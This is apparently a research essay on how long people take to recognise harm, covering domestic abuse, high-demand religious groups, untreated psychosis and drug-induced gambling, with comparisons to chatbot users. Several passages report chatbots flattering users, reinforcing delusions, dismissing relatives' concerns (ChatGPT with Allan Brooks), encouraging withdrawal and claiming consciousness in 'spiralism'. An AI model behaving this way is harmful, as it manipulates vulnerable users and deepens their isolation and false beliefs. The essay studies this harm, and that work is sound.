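The best British figures on delay come from SafeLives, a charity that collects records from domestic abuse services. SafeLives' *Length of abuse and access to services* (2018) gives the average time that different groups in England and Wales had lived with abuse before they reached a service:

| Group | Years of abuse before reaching a service |
|---|---|
| All clients | 3 |
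| Aged 16 to 17 | 1.5 |
| Aged over 60 | 6.5 |
| Still living with the abuser | 6 |
| Sent by police or health services | 2.1 |
| Contacted the service themselves | 4.9 |

Police referrals often follow an assault, and violent abuse may come to light sooner whoever notices it. Earlier discovery in these cases would not by itself show that outsiders discover abuse faster than victims do. Older people have also had more time to be in a long abusive relationship.

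SafeLives' *Insights Idva dataset 2024-25* (2025), which covers 1,627 cases handled by specialist advisers, again gives an average length of abuse of three years. This is probably a median (the middle value), because the mean would be at least 3.7 years even if every client's abuse had lasted the shortest time in its band (six years for the "6-10 years" band, for example). Among clients with a recorded length, a third had lived with abuse for six years or more. The average also varies between services. Solace's *Why does it take 7 years…* gives seven years for women using that charity's services.

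These figures measure the time from the start of the abuse to presentation, not to recognition, and many clients knew something was wrong well before they presented. In the 2024-25 data, 65% of clients had tried to end the relationship in the previous year. SafeLives' *Getting it right first time* (2015) found that 85% of victims had sought professional help, on average five times, in the year before they got effective help. For those victims, at least part of the delay came from the professionals. People who have never recognised the abuse are mostly missing from the data, unless the police or someone else refers them.

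### Two famous numbers

Many websites state that a victim tries to leave seven times before succeeding. The University of Warwick's *Staying or returning to an abusive relationship* credits the figure to the American National Domestic Violence Hotline. In January 2015 Jake Kabrud, a research assistant at Boise State University, tried to find the original study and asked several American experts. Their emails are in an archived mailing-list thread forwarded by Bang (2015), *Re: Looking for a source*.

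None of them could find a source for the number seven. The closest match was a 1986 book by Lewis Okun, which a colleague knew from a later handbook. It reportedly gave an average of five departures before the final one. Jacquelyn Campbell, a leading researcher in the field, had once looked for the number seven in Okun's work and not found it. SafeLives clients who had tried to leave in the past year had tried 2.3 times on average, but that figure leaves out any earlier attempts. There is therefore good evidence for repeated attempts to leave, but not for the number seven.

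Another popular claim is that a woman suffers a certain number of assaults, often given as 35, before she first calls the police. Strang, Neyroud and Sherman traced it to a 1979 study of 53 women in a small Canadian city, only 24% of the victims the researchers had hoped to interview. The researchers asked how many assaults came before one particular police call, which may not have been the first. The study therefore cannot support the claim, and the figure is not a reliable basis for estimating how long victims wait.

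### How people come to see it

In 1989 the nursing researcher Karen Landenburger proposed four stages of entrapment and recovery, based on interviews with abused women. In the first stage, binding, a woman wants the relationship to work and explains away warning signs. In the second, enduring, she puts up with the abuse, often feeling partly responsible and hiding it from others. In the third, disengaging, she begins to call the relationship abusive and looks for help. The fourth, recovering, starts after she leaves and includes making sense of what happened.

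In Landenburger's scheme, a woman can feel for years that something is wrong before she calls it abuse. The frightened Mexican students fit this description. But the stages are based on women's recollections, and people who return to a partner several times may not go through them in order.

Information about somebody else often changes people's minds. Jessica learned more about abuse from the Freedom Programme, a course for abused women. Julia, another woman in the Socialcaretalk interviews, finally recognised years of emotional, financial and sexual abuse after watching a television programme. In 2016 the BBC radio soap *The Archers* ran a long story about a woman whose husband controlled her, and Stark and Hester say it spread public understanding of coercive control. James, in New York state, had a very similar experience when he read about Allan Brooks.

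### An offence without a date

Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 made controlling or coercive behaviour a crime in England and Wales, with a maximum sentence of five years. The behaviour must occur "repeatedly or continuously", so prosecutors do not have to show that it began on a particular day. It must also have a serious effect, meaning that the victim either feared violence on at least two occasions or suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially affected daily life.

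This works around the missing date but causes a problem for people who recognise abuse late. A woman who believes her husband is protecting her may tell the police that she is neither frightened nor distressed. Scotland's Domestic Abuse Act of 2018 deals with this better. According to Stark and Hester, the test is whether the abuser could reasonably have understood that the behaviour would cause harm, and the victim does not have to prove that it did.

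Courts in England convicted only 59 people of controlling or coercive behaviour in the offence's first eight months. The Home Office's *Review of the controlling or coercive behaviour offence* later found that police learn of only a small part of such behaviour, and that victims and officers both have trouble recognising it. Officers who attend an incident have to ask about everything that came before it.

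### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

A chatbot lacks most of what makes an abusive partner dangerous, but some of the conditions that keep people from recognising harm sooner occur with both.

| Feature | Abusive partner | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to dominate | Usual | None |
| Violence | 72% of SafeLives clients had suffered it in the past year | None |
| Shared home or children | Common | None |
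| Isolation | The abuser cuts off friends and family | The user withdraws, sometimes with the chatbot's encouragement |
| Constant contact | The abuser often demands it | The user can have it at any hour |
| A single trusted interpreter | The partner explains events and other people's motives | ChatGPT did this for Brooks |
| Alternating kindness and cruelty | Associated with stronger attachment | Mostly steady praise |

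Under the British government's definition of controlling behaviour, a person exploits someone's resources "for personal gain" and deprives them of the means to escape. A chatbot company may earn more when people use its product for longer, but that is different from setting out to trap a particular person. An abuser can also pursue a victim who leaves. Stark and Hester cite a study in which more than 90% of women suffered further abuse after separation. A chatbot cannot go to the home of someone who has deleted the app. Fear of revenge therefore cannot explain why chatbot users report harm late, so failure to recognise the harm, or shame about it, probably explains more of the delay than it does in abusive relationships.

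Researchers disagree about how widely traumatic bonding applies. The review of trauma bonding includes hostages, trafficking victims and members of cults, but *The Invisible Abuser* describes research on those groups as being about physical captivity, in which the victim has little or no power to leave. A chatbot user, by contrast, can leave at any time. The theory also depends on cruelty alternating with kindness, while most chatbots in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied were consistently flattering. Users clearly become attached to chatbots, but Dutton and Painter's results don't explain why.

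Isolation and reliance on one source to interpret events are closer parallels. ChatGPT dismissed the objections of Brooks's brother much as a controlling partner might explain away a sister's concern. Relatives often notice the problem first in chatbot cases too. But withdrawal is also an early sign of psychosis, and a user may have stopped seeing friends before the chatbot had any influence. A doctor who treated such a patient mainly as the victim of a manipulative relationship might be slow to treat the psychosis.

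Stark's criticism of counting incidents applies to chatbots whether or not the user's relationship with the chatbot resembles abuse. A developer whose safety tool scores each reply separately repeats the mistake of the Northumberland police. But developers are in a better position than the police were, because they can use chat logs, whereas abuse victims seldom have a full record of what their partner said.

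Chatbot harm may also seem to be discovered sooner because chatbots are new. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so nobody could yet have spent six years in a harmful relationship with it, as a third of SafeLives clients had with their abusers.

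## High-demand religious and political groups: how members come to doubt and leave

A member of a high-demand group can spend every day among people who all share the group's beliefs, whereas an abused partner may still have friends who disagree with the abuser. Critics often call high-demand groups cults, while sociologists prefer "new religious movements" for the religious ones. Researchers have followed people as they join and leave these groups since the 1970s, and they know much more about how many members leave than about when members begin to doubt.

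### How many join and how many stay

The best-known figures concern the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea and whose followers the press called Moonies. Many parents in the 1970s believed that it brainwashed recruits. The sociologist Eileen Barker interviewed a random sample of its British members, often for eight hours or more, and lived in its centres for days or weeks. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls that she also tracked more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, about 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members in 1981. Most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years.

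Marc Galanter found similar turnover among 104 potential recruits in the United States, and James Beckford estimated that about three-quarters of British recruits left within a year.

The church looked more stable to visitors. *Living the Divine Principle* (Barker, 1978) reports that roughly half of the church's 300 or so British members had belonged for at least three years. This is compatible with high turnover, because people who stay accumulate. Suppose 100 people join a group every year, of whom 90 leave after one year and 10 after ten years. At any time the group has 90 short-term members and 100 long-term ones, so more than half of the people a visitor meets will be long-term members.

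### How a group answers doubts

The Unification Church had an answer to most of its members' doubts. Someone who suspected a leader was wrong still had a reason to obey, because the group would learn from a mistake if everyone made it together. Hunger and exhaustion counted as "indemnity", a way of making up for past wrongs that helped to restore the world. When the demands became severe, members told each other that this was necessary but temporary. They also blamed problems on people's hearts and never on structures, according to Barker, so an unhappy member would tend to blame themselves.

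The church's beliefs also explained criticism in advance. Members saw history as a struggle between God and Satan, with much of the outside world under Satan's influence, so they expected hostile newspaper articles. Most spent their days selling flowers and pamphlets to strangers but had little deep contact with outsiders. One young woman said she could talk to her parents about the dog, but when she tried to explain her beliefs, they argued or changed the subject. Their reaction probably made the church seem like the only place where she could talk seriously.

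Members could not safely confide in each other either, because the listener might feel obliged to report doubts to the leaders. Barker found that because she was an outsider living among them, members could have conversations with her that they could hardly have with anyone else.

Leaving also becomes harder with time. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, notes that members may have married, had children and made a home within the group, and cut themselves off from old friends and family. To leave, someone who gave up a career for a belief also has to accept that they gave it up for nothing.

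The sociologist Janja Lalich spent more than ten years in the Democratic Workers Party, a small Marxist group in California. Her 2004 book compares it with Heaven's Gate, a religious group in which 39 members killed themselves in 1997. She argues that committed members make real decisions and can give reasons for them, but that the group has narrowed the options they can take seriously. She calls this "bounded choice". Allan Brooks was in a similar position when he kept testing his theory by asking ChatGPT about it. Lalich's idea explains how a person can feel free at every step without noticing the constraint, but it comes from only two groups and does not predict who will leave.

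### What ends membership

None of this keeps most people in. The sociologist Stuart Wright compared 45 people who had left voluntarily with 45 who had stayed, drawn from the Unification Church, Hare Krishna and the Children of God. Several things prompted people to leave:

- more contact with the outside world
- a close relationship, often a romance, that the group did not control
- a sense that the promised change in the world was not coming
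- a lack of the emotional support they expected from the group
- leaders who did not live up to the group's ideals

The first two gave a member someone else to talk to, and the rest gave them evidence that was hard to explain away.

In a survey of 101 former members of Spanish groups they considered abusive, most had left after a period of reflection, without outside intervention, and disillusionment was the main reason they gave. *The reasons for linking to coercive sects*, which also covers 101 Spanish former members, found that most had become involved gradually.

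For *Becoming an Ex* (1988), Helen Rose Ebaugh, a sociologist and former nun, interviewed 185 people who had given up an important role, including former nuns, doctors and divorced people. They first had doubts, then looked for alternatives, reached a turning point and finally built an identity as, for example, a former nun or doctor. The turning point could be a minor event that gave them an excuse to act on doubts they already had. Because it makes the best story afterwards, former members who are asked when they realised something was wrong may give the date of the turning point, long after their first doubt. Ebaugh interviewed only people who had left, so her stages leave out those who doubted and stayed.

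Forcing people out often failed. From the mid-1970s, some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they renounced the group. According to Barker, many of the children went back more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents, although most would probably have left without being forced.

Deprogramming also makes it harder to say how long membership lasts. Two American surveys of former members, one by Conway, Siegelman and Coggins and the other by the psychologist Michael Langone, produced very different averages:

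| | Conway, Siegelman and Coggins | Langone |
|---|---|---|
| Former members surveyed | 426 | 301 |
| Groups they had belonged to | 48 | 101 |
| Share from the Unification Church | 44% | 5% |
| Share deprogrammed | 70% | 13% |
| Average time in the group | 2.7 years | 6.7 years |

In the first survey, how long members stayed often depended on when their parents acted. Neither average measures how long members took to recognise a problem, because people can doubt for years before they leave, or leave while still content with the group and see a problem only later. Studies of leaving seldom date the first doubt separately, and such dates would be unreliable because people remember their own past beliefs poorly. There is also no dependable average for the time between leaving and seeking help, partly because many former members never seek any.

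### *When Prophecy Fails*

A famous study seems to contradict the idea that disappointment makes people leave. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that when no saucer came, Martin said she had received a message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Committed members then supposedly became more convinced and began to seek converts. Festinger explained such behaviour with his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find conflicting thoughts uncomfortable and change one of them to ease the discomfort.

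Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the researchers' notes, which had been sealed in Festinger's archive. The group had been seeking converts for months before the flood date. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's closest followers, had published her prophecy in a magazine in September, and the researchers had watched him work hard to persuade a group of visiting boys.

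The observers had also strengthened the beliefs they were studying. Martin took the unexplained arrival of two of them as independent confirmation of her message. Riecken became a revered figure known as Brother Henry. On the night of the failure, he told Laughead that he was losing faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and added, "I can't afford to doubt." Sacrifice often does affect people this way, but Laughead said this to comfort Riecken, who was only pretending to need it. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone, and Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

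The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. She then taught for decades under another name. Kelly examined 24 volumes of her teachings and found no defense of the prophecy in them.

Kelly's conclusion that every major claim in the book is false goes too far, because his own evidence includes signs that belief lasted at least several days. At a hideout after Christmas, Martin was still insisting that aliens had come in disguise. She had repeatedly sent her followers outside to meet the saucers, so her statement to the magazine may have been a change in her account of what she had believed rather than a plain admission of error. The historian Aaron Gulyas objects in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that the commitment of Martin and the Laugheads to UFO beliefs deepened after the failure. Martin gave up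 a prediction tied to a date but kept her belief that aliens spoke to her, which could not be disproved by a date passing.

The evidence for cognitive dissonance does not depend on this one group. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a defence co-written by Cindy Harmon-Jones, points to thousands of later experiments. In one, Christians who accepted as true an article claiming that Jesus was not the son of God later believed in his divinity more strongly. A large 2024 replication, in which people wrote essays against their own opinions, had mixed results. Their opinions moved towards the essay, as the theory predicts, but giving them a choice about writing it did not increase the effect. Defenders reply that even participants in the low-choice group felt fairly free to refuse.

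Balch and colleagues found in 1983 that a failed prediction left a Baha'i group smaller and less convinced, and studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that members made less effort to win converts after a failure. These findings contradict the popular lesson that a failed prediction usually makes believers more determined. Kelly adds that scholars have overestimated how often groups survive, because surviving groups are easier to find than defunct ones. A clear failure can therefore help someone recognize a false belief sooner, as it eventually did for Brooks, provided that the belief includes a prediction that can fail.

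### Manipulation that members cannot see

Clinicians and sociologists have argued for decades about whether members who seem content are victims of manipulation. The psychologist Margaret Singer, who treated many former members, thought that some were. Her first condition for what she called thought reform was that the person be unaware of how the group was changing them, one step at a time. Langone also emphasised deception. If they are right, a member's sincere assurance is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. But a theory that discounts every denial is hard to test, because a contented member would say the same thing whether or not anyone had manipulated them.

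Sociologists answer that the techniques are neither irresistible nor irreversible, since nine in ten workshop guests go home without joining and most who join soon leave. Critics of Barker draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Almost 4% of the workshop guests became lasting members, they argue, whereas only about 1% of those who attend Billy Graham's evangelical rallies come forward, and these people then go back to their jobs and families. The comparison is unfair to the church, because its guests had already agreed to a residential course.

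Neither percentage shows whether the few who stayed understood what was happening to them. The sociologist Stephen Kent describes brainwashing as a way of keeping members rather than recruiting them, and Barker's workshop figures cannot rule this out for long-term members. In 1987 the American Psychological Association rejected a report by a task force that Singer had led for lacking scientific rigour, but said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue.

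Wright's interviews seem to favour the sociologists, since 91% of the former members said they had taken part entirely voluntarily. *Book Review* (1991), the Cultic Studies Journal's review of his monograph, quotes his remark on the "almost complete absence of brainwashing accusations". But Wright chose people who had left voluntarily, so he would have missed anyone whose family had removed them. Singer could also reply that people who never noticed the manipulation would call their membership voluntary.

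### Who shapes a former member's account

Sociologists also argue that former members learn how to describe their past from the people who receive them when they leave. In *A critique of brainwashing claims*, Richardson notes that proponents of the brainwashing idea traced it to Soviet purge trials and the Chinese treatment of prisoners of war. He calls it an appealing explanation for why young people join. It can spare parents and former members some difficult questions about what the group offered.

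Lewis's *Member versus Ex-member Profiles* reports a high correlation between former members' hostility to their old group and their exposure to anti-cult organisations. The organisations may have made people hostile, or people who were already angry may have sought them out. In the Spanish survey, however, former members who had been in contact with such organisations gave much the same account of their groups as those who had not, and their reports of abuse remained stable when researchers asked again more than two and a half years later. But everyone in that survey already considered their group abusive, so it could not show whether the organisations had led anyone to that view.

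Barker once saw this pressure at a meeting of FAIR, a British organisation critical of cults. The audience, mostly relatives, pressed four former members to explain how their groups had brainwashed them. The speakers said that they had liked the ideas and the people but later became disillusioned or wanted to move on. A woman shouted, "We don't want to hear this", and others agreed. The speakers kept to their own version, so former members do not always say what their listeners want. But a less confident speaker might have done so, and someone who depended on the audience for friendship would have found it harder to disagree.

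### Discovery, reinterpretation or both

A woman might join a group in 1978, leave in 1980 because she is bored, and say in 1986 that the group manipulated her. She may have discovered a new fact, for example that her recruiters had orders to hide the group's name, or she may have reinterpreted recruiting that she remembers exactly as she always did. Both can happen together, because reinterpreting the past may prompt her to ask questions that turn up new facts.

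A reinterpretation can be correct. A wife who learns what coercive control is may understand her marriage better than she did while it lasted. But whether someone learned new facts or reinterpreted known ones affects what a long discovery latency means. The recruited woman's latency is eight years in either case. If her recruiters hid something, a better-informed outsider could have warned her in 1978. But if only her judgement changed, an interviewer in 1980 would have heard about every relevant event and recorded no harm.

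Records from the time can help to separate the two. In an interview later in life, Dorothy Martin traced her powers to a car accident and a miraculous recovery from cancer, and left out the failed prophecy. Anyone relying on that interview would get the history wrong, but researchers can still check it against the notes and magazines from 1954. They can check former chatbot users' accounts against chat logs in the same way, although the logs can't establish whether a user was right to feel content at the time.

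### Spiralism

Some chatbot users have formed something like a religious movement. "Spiralism" is Adele Lopez's name for a loose set of mystical ideas that appeared in many people's conversations with chatbots and then in online communities. According to The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*, the chatbots wrote of "recursion", "resonance" and above all spirals, and followers believe this language shows that the AI is revealing hidden truths. Involvement often begins when a chatbot convinces someone that it is conscious. The welcome message on the Reddit forum r/EchoSpiral addresses people for whom the model stopped "behaving like a tool" and became a mirror.

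Users spread these ideas with prompts they call "seeds" or "spores", which bring out a similar character in another person's chatbot. The news digest CultNEWS101 (2025) reports that experts see no traditional cult structure, and quotes one comparison to "a shared spiritual hobby". The label "cult" can mislead because spiralism, unlike the Unification Church, has no leader like Moon to interpret doctrine and no shared house for members to move out of.

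TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* describes an investigation by CivAI, which tracked these chatbot characters. Most of the cases seemed to have started with GPT-4o, but users moved their characters to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude. A problem may therefore have begun with a different company's product from the one a person is using when they recognise it. Lopez also produced similar behaviour in a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before spiralism spread, so it cannot simply have been copying spiralist posts.

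Outsiders can work out when these communities began because their members post in public. Gizmodo's *The cult of the chatbot is rising* reports that Lopez traced their beginnings to before the update that made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, and suggested a possible link to ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. Outsiders have no such record of private conversations. About 30% of the characters that CivAI tracked went on to organise a project such as a community or a manifesto. The share among all such characters is probably lower, because those that never appeared in public would have been much harder to track.

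### Delusions without a congregation

Most people with chatbot delusions do not share them with a group of believers. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* describes how shared belief could break up into "dyadic bubbles", each consisting of one person and one AI with their own standards for what is true. Some users should therefore find it easier to leave than members of a high-demand group do. These users have no spouse or home tied to the bubble, and no fellow believer to report their doubts to a leader, so they can leave in an evening if they see a reason to.

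People who joined the Unification Church could see that others who had joined with them were leaving, and could hear why. A user alone with a chatbot sees nobody leave, which may be why a newspaper article about a stranger had such an effect on James in New York state. Users with delusions are also harder to sample, because nobody outside a chatbot company has a list of them, whereas Barker could draw a random sample from a membership list.

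Support groups such as the Human Line Project partly fill this gap by putting people in touch with others who have left. People who had been through such episodes also supplied the word "spiral". But a group could influence its members' accounts, as sociologists suspect anti-cult organisations do. Someone who arrives thinking "I was stupid" may come to think "the product harmed me", and the second account may be more accurate. Researchers could find out how often this happens by asking newcomers for a written account before their first meeting and again six months later, then checking both against the chat logs.

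## Two medical delays: untreated psychosis and gambling caused by a drug

Researchers who study high-demand groups seldom date a member's first doubt, but psychiatrists have been dating the onset of psychosis for decades. They call the time from onset to the start of treatment the duration of untreated psychosis. It can be much longer than the time to recognition, because a family may know something is wrong for months before getting help. Doctors have also seen a different delay, in which patients taking certain drugs for Parkinson's disease began to gamble compulsively and at first nobody connected the gambling to the drug.

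### Dating the start of psychosis

Psychosis often develops gradually, so researchers need a rule for when it begins. In TIPS, a Scandinavian study of early detection, they rated symptoms such as delusions, hallucinations and suspiciousness on a scale from 1 to 7. *Long-Term Follow-Up of the TIPS Early Detection in Psychosis Study* (Hegelstad, Larsen and colleagues, 2012) dates the start of psychosis to when one of these symptoms first reached 4, and the end of the untreated period to the first adequate treatment.

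*Lead-Time Bias Confounds Association Between Duration of Untreated Psychosis and Illness Course* (Jonas, Fochtmann and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers dated the onset of psychosis in 287 people in Suffolk County, New York, who had schizophrenia or a closely related illness. Interviewers asked patients when each symptom had first appeared, spoke to people close to them, and consulted school and medical records. Two years after the first hospital admission, psychiatrists used this information to settle on a date. Some patients had been psychotic for many years before they were admitted, 24 in the longest case, so the dates depended partly on old memories.

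Other researchers start counting from the first psychiatric symptom of any kind, or from the first change in behaviour. Some stop at the first contact with a mental health professional, others at the first antipsychotic drug or hospital stay. Salazar de Pablo, Aymerich and colleagues (2023), in *What is the duration of untreated psychosis worldwide?*, pooled 369 studies and found that 148 gave no definition.

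The mean duration across these studies was 42.6 weeks, but the median was 14. The mean is much higher because a few people go untreated for years. Suppose ten patients wait 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 20, 30, 60 and 260 weeks. Their median wait is 14 weeks and their mean is about 42. Without the person who waited five years, the mean would drop to under 18 weeks, but the median would drop only to 12.

The World Health Organization and an international association of psychosis specialists recommended in 2005 that services bring the mean duration of untreated psychosis below three months. Treating typical patients faster would do little to lower the mean, which depends heavily on the longest waits. Such figures also leave out people who never reach treatment and some who do. In the TIPS study, 23% of eligible patients declined to join, and they had gone untreated for an average of 32 weeks, compared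 with 10 weeks for those who agreed.

### What causes the delay

Lack of insight is an obvious cause of delay. A man who believes that his neighbours are poisoning him has a reason to call the police, but not to see a psychiatrist. It is hard to say how many weeks this adds, because he may also live alone or have a slowly developing illness.

*Associations between rural/urban status, duration of untreated psychosis and mode of onset*, a study of patient records in the East of England, found that psychosis went untreated for a median of 619.5 days when it had developed gradually and 17 days when it had come on suddenly. Some of this gap may be circular, since clinicians are likely to describe an onset as gradual when the symptoms go back a long way. But a sudden change is also much easier for other people to notice.

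Families and patients may recognise an illness and still delay seeking help. Salazar de Pablo and colleagues list fear of stigma and fear of forced treatment among the barriers to early detection. Teaching people the symptoms of psychosis would not remove these fears.

Services can be slow as well. *Pathways to mental health services for young people*, a systematic review, covers ten studies that separated the time before a patient first contacted anyone for help from the time between that contact and treatment. The wait after first contact was longer in six studies, the wait before it was longer in three, and the two were equal in one.

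### A campaign to shorten the delay

TIPS tested whether a health service could reduce the delay. It covered two health districts in the Norwegian county of Rogaland, with about 370,000 people. From 1997 to 2000, the programme publicised the signs of psychosis in newspapers, on the radio and in cinemas. According to *Exploring key determinants of health among individuals with serious mental Illness*, it also gave information to GPs, social workers and health staff in high schools. Patients, relatives and friends could telephone a specialist detection team directly.

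Two other districts, one in Oslo and one in Roskilde, Denmark, had no such programme. Together they had about 295,000 people, and they were similar to Rogaland in education, income and job opportunities. Patients in all four districts followed the same two-year treatment plan of antipsychotic medication, supportive psychotherapy and family education. Differences between the areas should therefore have come mainly from how early they found patients, although the districts were not randomly assigned.

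The median delay in Rogaland fell from 26 weeks before the programme to 5 weeks during it, when the median in Oslo and Roskilde was 16 weeks. But one patient who joined the study in Rogaland during the programme had been psychotic for 1,196 weeks, or 23 years. A campaign can lower the median by bringing in people who have just become ill, without doing much for those who have been ill for years.

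The intensive advertising then stopped for about four years, although the detection teams carried on. Joa and colleagues reported in 2008 that the median delay had gone back up to about 15 weeks. This is good evidence that the advertising mattered, because the same county had the same teams in both periods. It also suggests that people stop looking for signs of psychosis once the reminders end.

The full programme resumed in 2005, and Science Norway later reported a treatment delay of seven to eight weeks. *Variation in duration of untreated psychosis in an 18-year perspective* found that the delay in Rogaland varied with the intensity and content of the campaigns, and recommended keeping them intensive and consistent.

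Similar public campaigns in Australia and Canada had no demonstrable effect on the delay, according to *Don't turn your back on the symptoms of psychosis*, which describes a later trial in Birmingham, England. Neither education for GPs nor specialist early-intervention services seem to be enough on their own. TIPS combined a public campaign with a team that people could call directly, so someone who recognised the symptoms could act the same day.

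### Patients ten years later

Hegelstad and colleagues followed up the TIPS patients after ten years. They counted patients as recovered if their symptoms were in remission and they had spent the past year living independently, seeing other people, and working, studying or running a home full time.

| | Rogaland | Oslo and Roskilde |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at the start | 141 | 140 |
| Assessed after ten years | 101 | 73 |
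| Symptoms in remission | 52.5% | 47.9% |
| In full-time employment | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Recovered | 30.7% | 15.1% |

Twice as many patients had recovered in Rogaland as elsewhere, but the difference came mostly from employment. Remission rates were similar, and Rogaland patients who had not recovered tended to be more excitable and impulsive than those elsewhere. Early detection may have helped people stay in work or education by reaching them before the illness forced them out. But a somewhat better local job market could have had the same effect, although the researchers considered the areas' job markets similar.

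Many patients had dropped out by then, especially in Oslo and Roskilde, where those who left had been more severely ill. This probably made the comparison areas look better than they were. Even if every missing patient is counted as not recovered, the recovery rate was higher in Rogaland, at 22% (31 of 141 patients), than in the comparison areas, at 8% (11 of 140).

Among patients assessed after ten years, those from Rogaland had also been about five years younger at the start and had milder symptoms. The milder symptoms could be a benefit of early treatment, but they could also mean that the programme attracted people who would have done well anyway. Coming from Rogaland predicted recovery, and how long a patient had waited for treatment added little to the prediction. Hegelstad and colleagues suggest that the programme also made treatment easier to get for people without dramatic symptoms,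 however long they had been ill.

*20 year follow-up of the TIPS study*, by Weibell, Hegelstad and colleagues, reports preliminary results for 77 of the original patients. About 31% had fully recovered, and the researchers conclude that early detection appears to improve the chances of stable remission over decades. However, their figures combine all the areas, so they cannot show how much early detection contributed to recovery.

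### Better results from an earlier start

Early detection can make outcomes look better even if treatment does nothing. Imagine two men who become psychotic on the same day. On a 100-point scale of how well they cope with daily life, both start at 60 and lose four points a year, with or without treatment. One sees a doctor immediately and the other after three years. Two years after their first appointments, the first man scores 52 and the second scores 40, because the second has been ill for five years by then. The two men have the same score on any given date, but measuring from the first appointment makes early treatment seem to have saved 12 points.

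This error is known as lead-time bias. Jonas and colleagues looked for it in the Suffolk County patients, using 2,137 ratings of how well they functioned between childhood and 20 years after their first admission. Patients with a long delay functioned worse than those with a short delay at admission and for the next two years, but they had functioned no worse before the illness, and the difference was no longer significant at later follow-ups. Most of their decline came before admission, while patients with a short delay declined mostly afterwards. When the researchers measured time from the onset of psychosis instead of from admission, the length of the delay no longer predicted how patients fared.

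The result counts against the theory that untreated psychosis does lasting damage, but it does not show that early treatment is useless. Everyone in the cohort had been in hospital, and many received intermittent care, mostly medication, which may have been too little to change the course of the illness. Critics pointed to the number of patients who dropped out and argued that results from such a cohort may not apply to modern services. They also argued that treating people sooner is worthwhile because it shortens their suffering. Jonas and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that early intervention is ineffective.

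Lead-time bias is unlikely to explain the ten-year TIPS results, because the median delay in Rogaland was 11 weeks shorter than in the comparison areas, a small difference over a decade. The bias could matter more for the one-year results. A chatbot developer that began contacting troubled users earlier would face the same bias if it measured their recovery from the day of contact, because it would be comparing people at different stages of the same problem.

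### Drugs that led patients to gamble

People with Parkinson's disease have too little dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps to control movement. Doctors treat them with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. They also prescribe these drugs for restless legs syndrome, which causes an urge to move the legs. Martins, Faria and colleagues explain in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (2021) that the drugs act on the brain's reward pathways as well as on movement. Some patients who take them develop an impulse-control disorder, in which they cannot resist gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour that harms them or other people.

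| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1997 | The United States approves the agonists pramipexole and ropinirole for Parkinson's disease |
| 2000 | Doctors first report compulsive gambling in patients taking dopamine drugs for Parkinson's |
| 2005 | The American label for pramipexole begins to mention compulsive behaviour, and ropinirole gains approval for restless legs |
| 2006 | Researchers publish an association between dopamine agonists and impulse-control disorders |
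| 2010 | The DOMINION study measures how common the disorders are |

Earlier hints had appeared in the 1980s, when doctors saw patients become addicted to levodopa, an older Parkinson's drug (*The role of dopamine in risk taking*).

DOMINION found that 13.6% of 3,090 patients in North America had had an impulse-control disorder in the previous six months, and that 5% had a gambling problem. Among patients taking dopamine agonists, 17% had had an impulse-control disorder. DOMINION provided the best estimate of how common the problem was, 13 years after pramipexole and ropinirole were approved.

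Some people doubted that the drugs were responsible. Gendreau and Potenza (2014), in *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists*, mention studies suggesting that these behaviours might be no more common in patients taking agonists than in the general population. Because publicity could affect the evidence, Gendreau and Potenza also compared reports to the American regulator from 2004, before most of the behaviours had attracted publicity, with reports from 2007.

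Later surveys make chance a less likely explanation. In Spain, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* found the disorders in 12.7% of patients and 1.6% of people without Parkinson's. The disease itself could explain that gap. But Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found signs of a disorder in 15.4% of patients in Luxembourg who were taking an agonist and 6.9% of those who were not. Doctors had not assigned agonists at random, so other differences between the patients could explain part of this gap.

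### Why patients and doctors missed the link

The behaviour often began long after the first dose. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* (Staubo, Størset and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than half of patients on agonists had periods of impaired impulse control within five years. That is far more than the 17% found over six months in DOMINION, so many of these problems must start late or come and go. A patient who has taken a drug for three years without trouble has little reason to suspect it when he starts to gamble.

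Gambling also feels like a choice. A patient who feels sick after taking a tablet will probably wonder whether the tablet caused it, but one who drives to a casino has decided to go and can say why. Plenty of people gamble too much without taking any drug, so everyone has a more familiar explanation than the drug. Doctors also had less reason to expect gambling because they generally thought of people with Parkinson's as cautious, industrious and unlikely to seek novelty.

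Staubo and colleagues suggest that patients with the most severe problems may hide them from relatives and doctors because they are ashamed or do not want a lower dose of a drug that helps them move.

Relatives were less helpful here than they have been with psychosis linked to chatbots. Staubo and colleagues asked 42 patients and their caregivers to fill in the same questionnaires separately. Neither group consistently reported more problems on the main questionnaire, and on the second, patients reported slightly more. Three patients' own answers put them above the cut-off for compulsive sexual behaviour, but their caregivers' answers did not. People can hide gambling or pornography use from their relatives more easily than they can hide a delusion.

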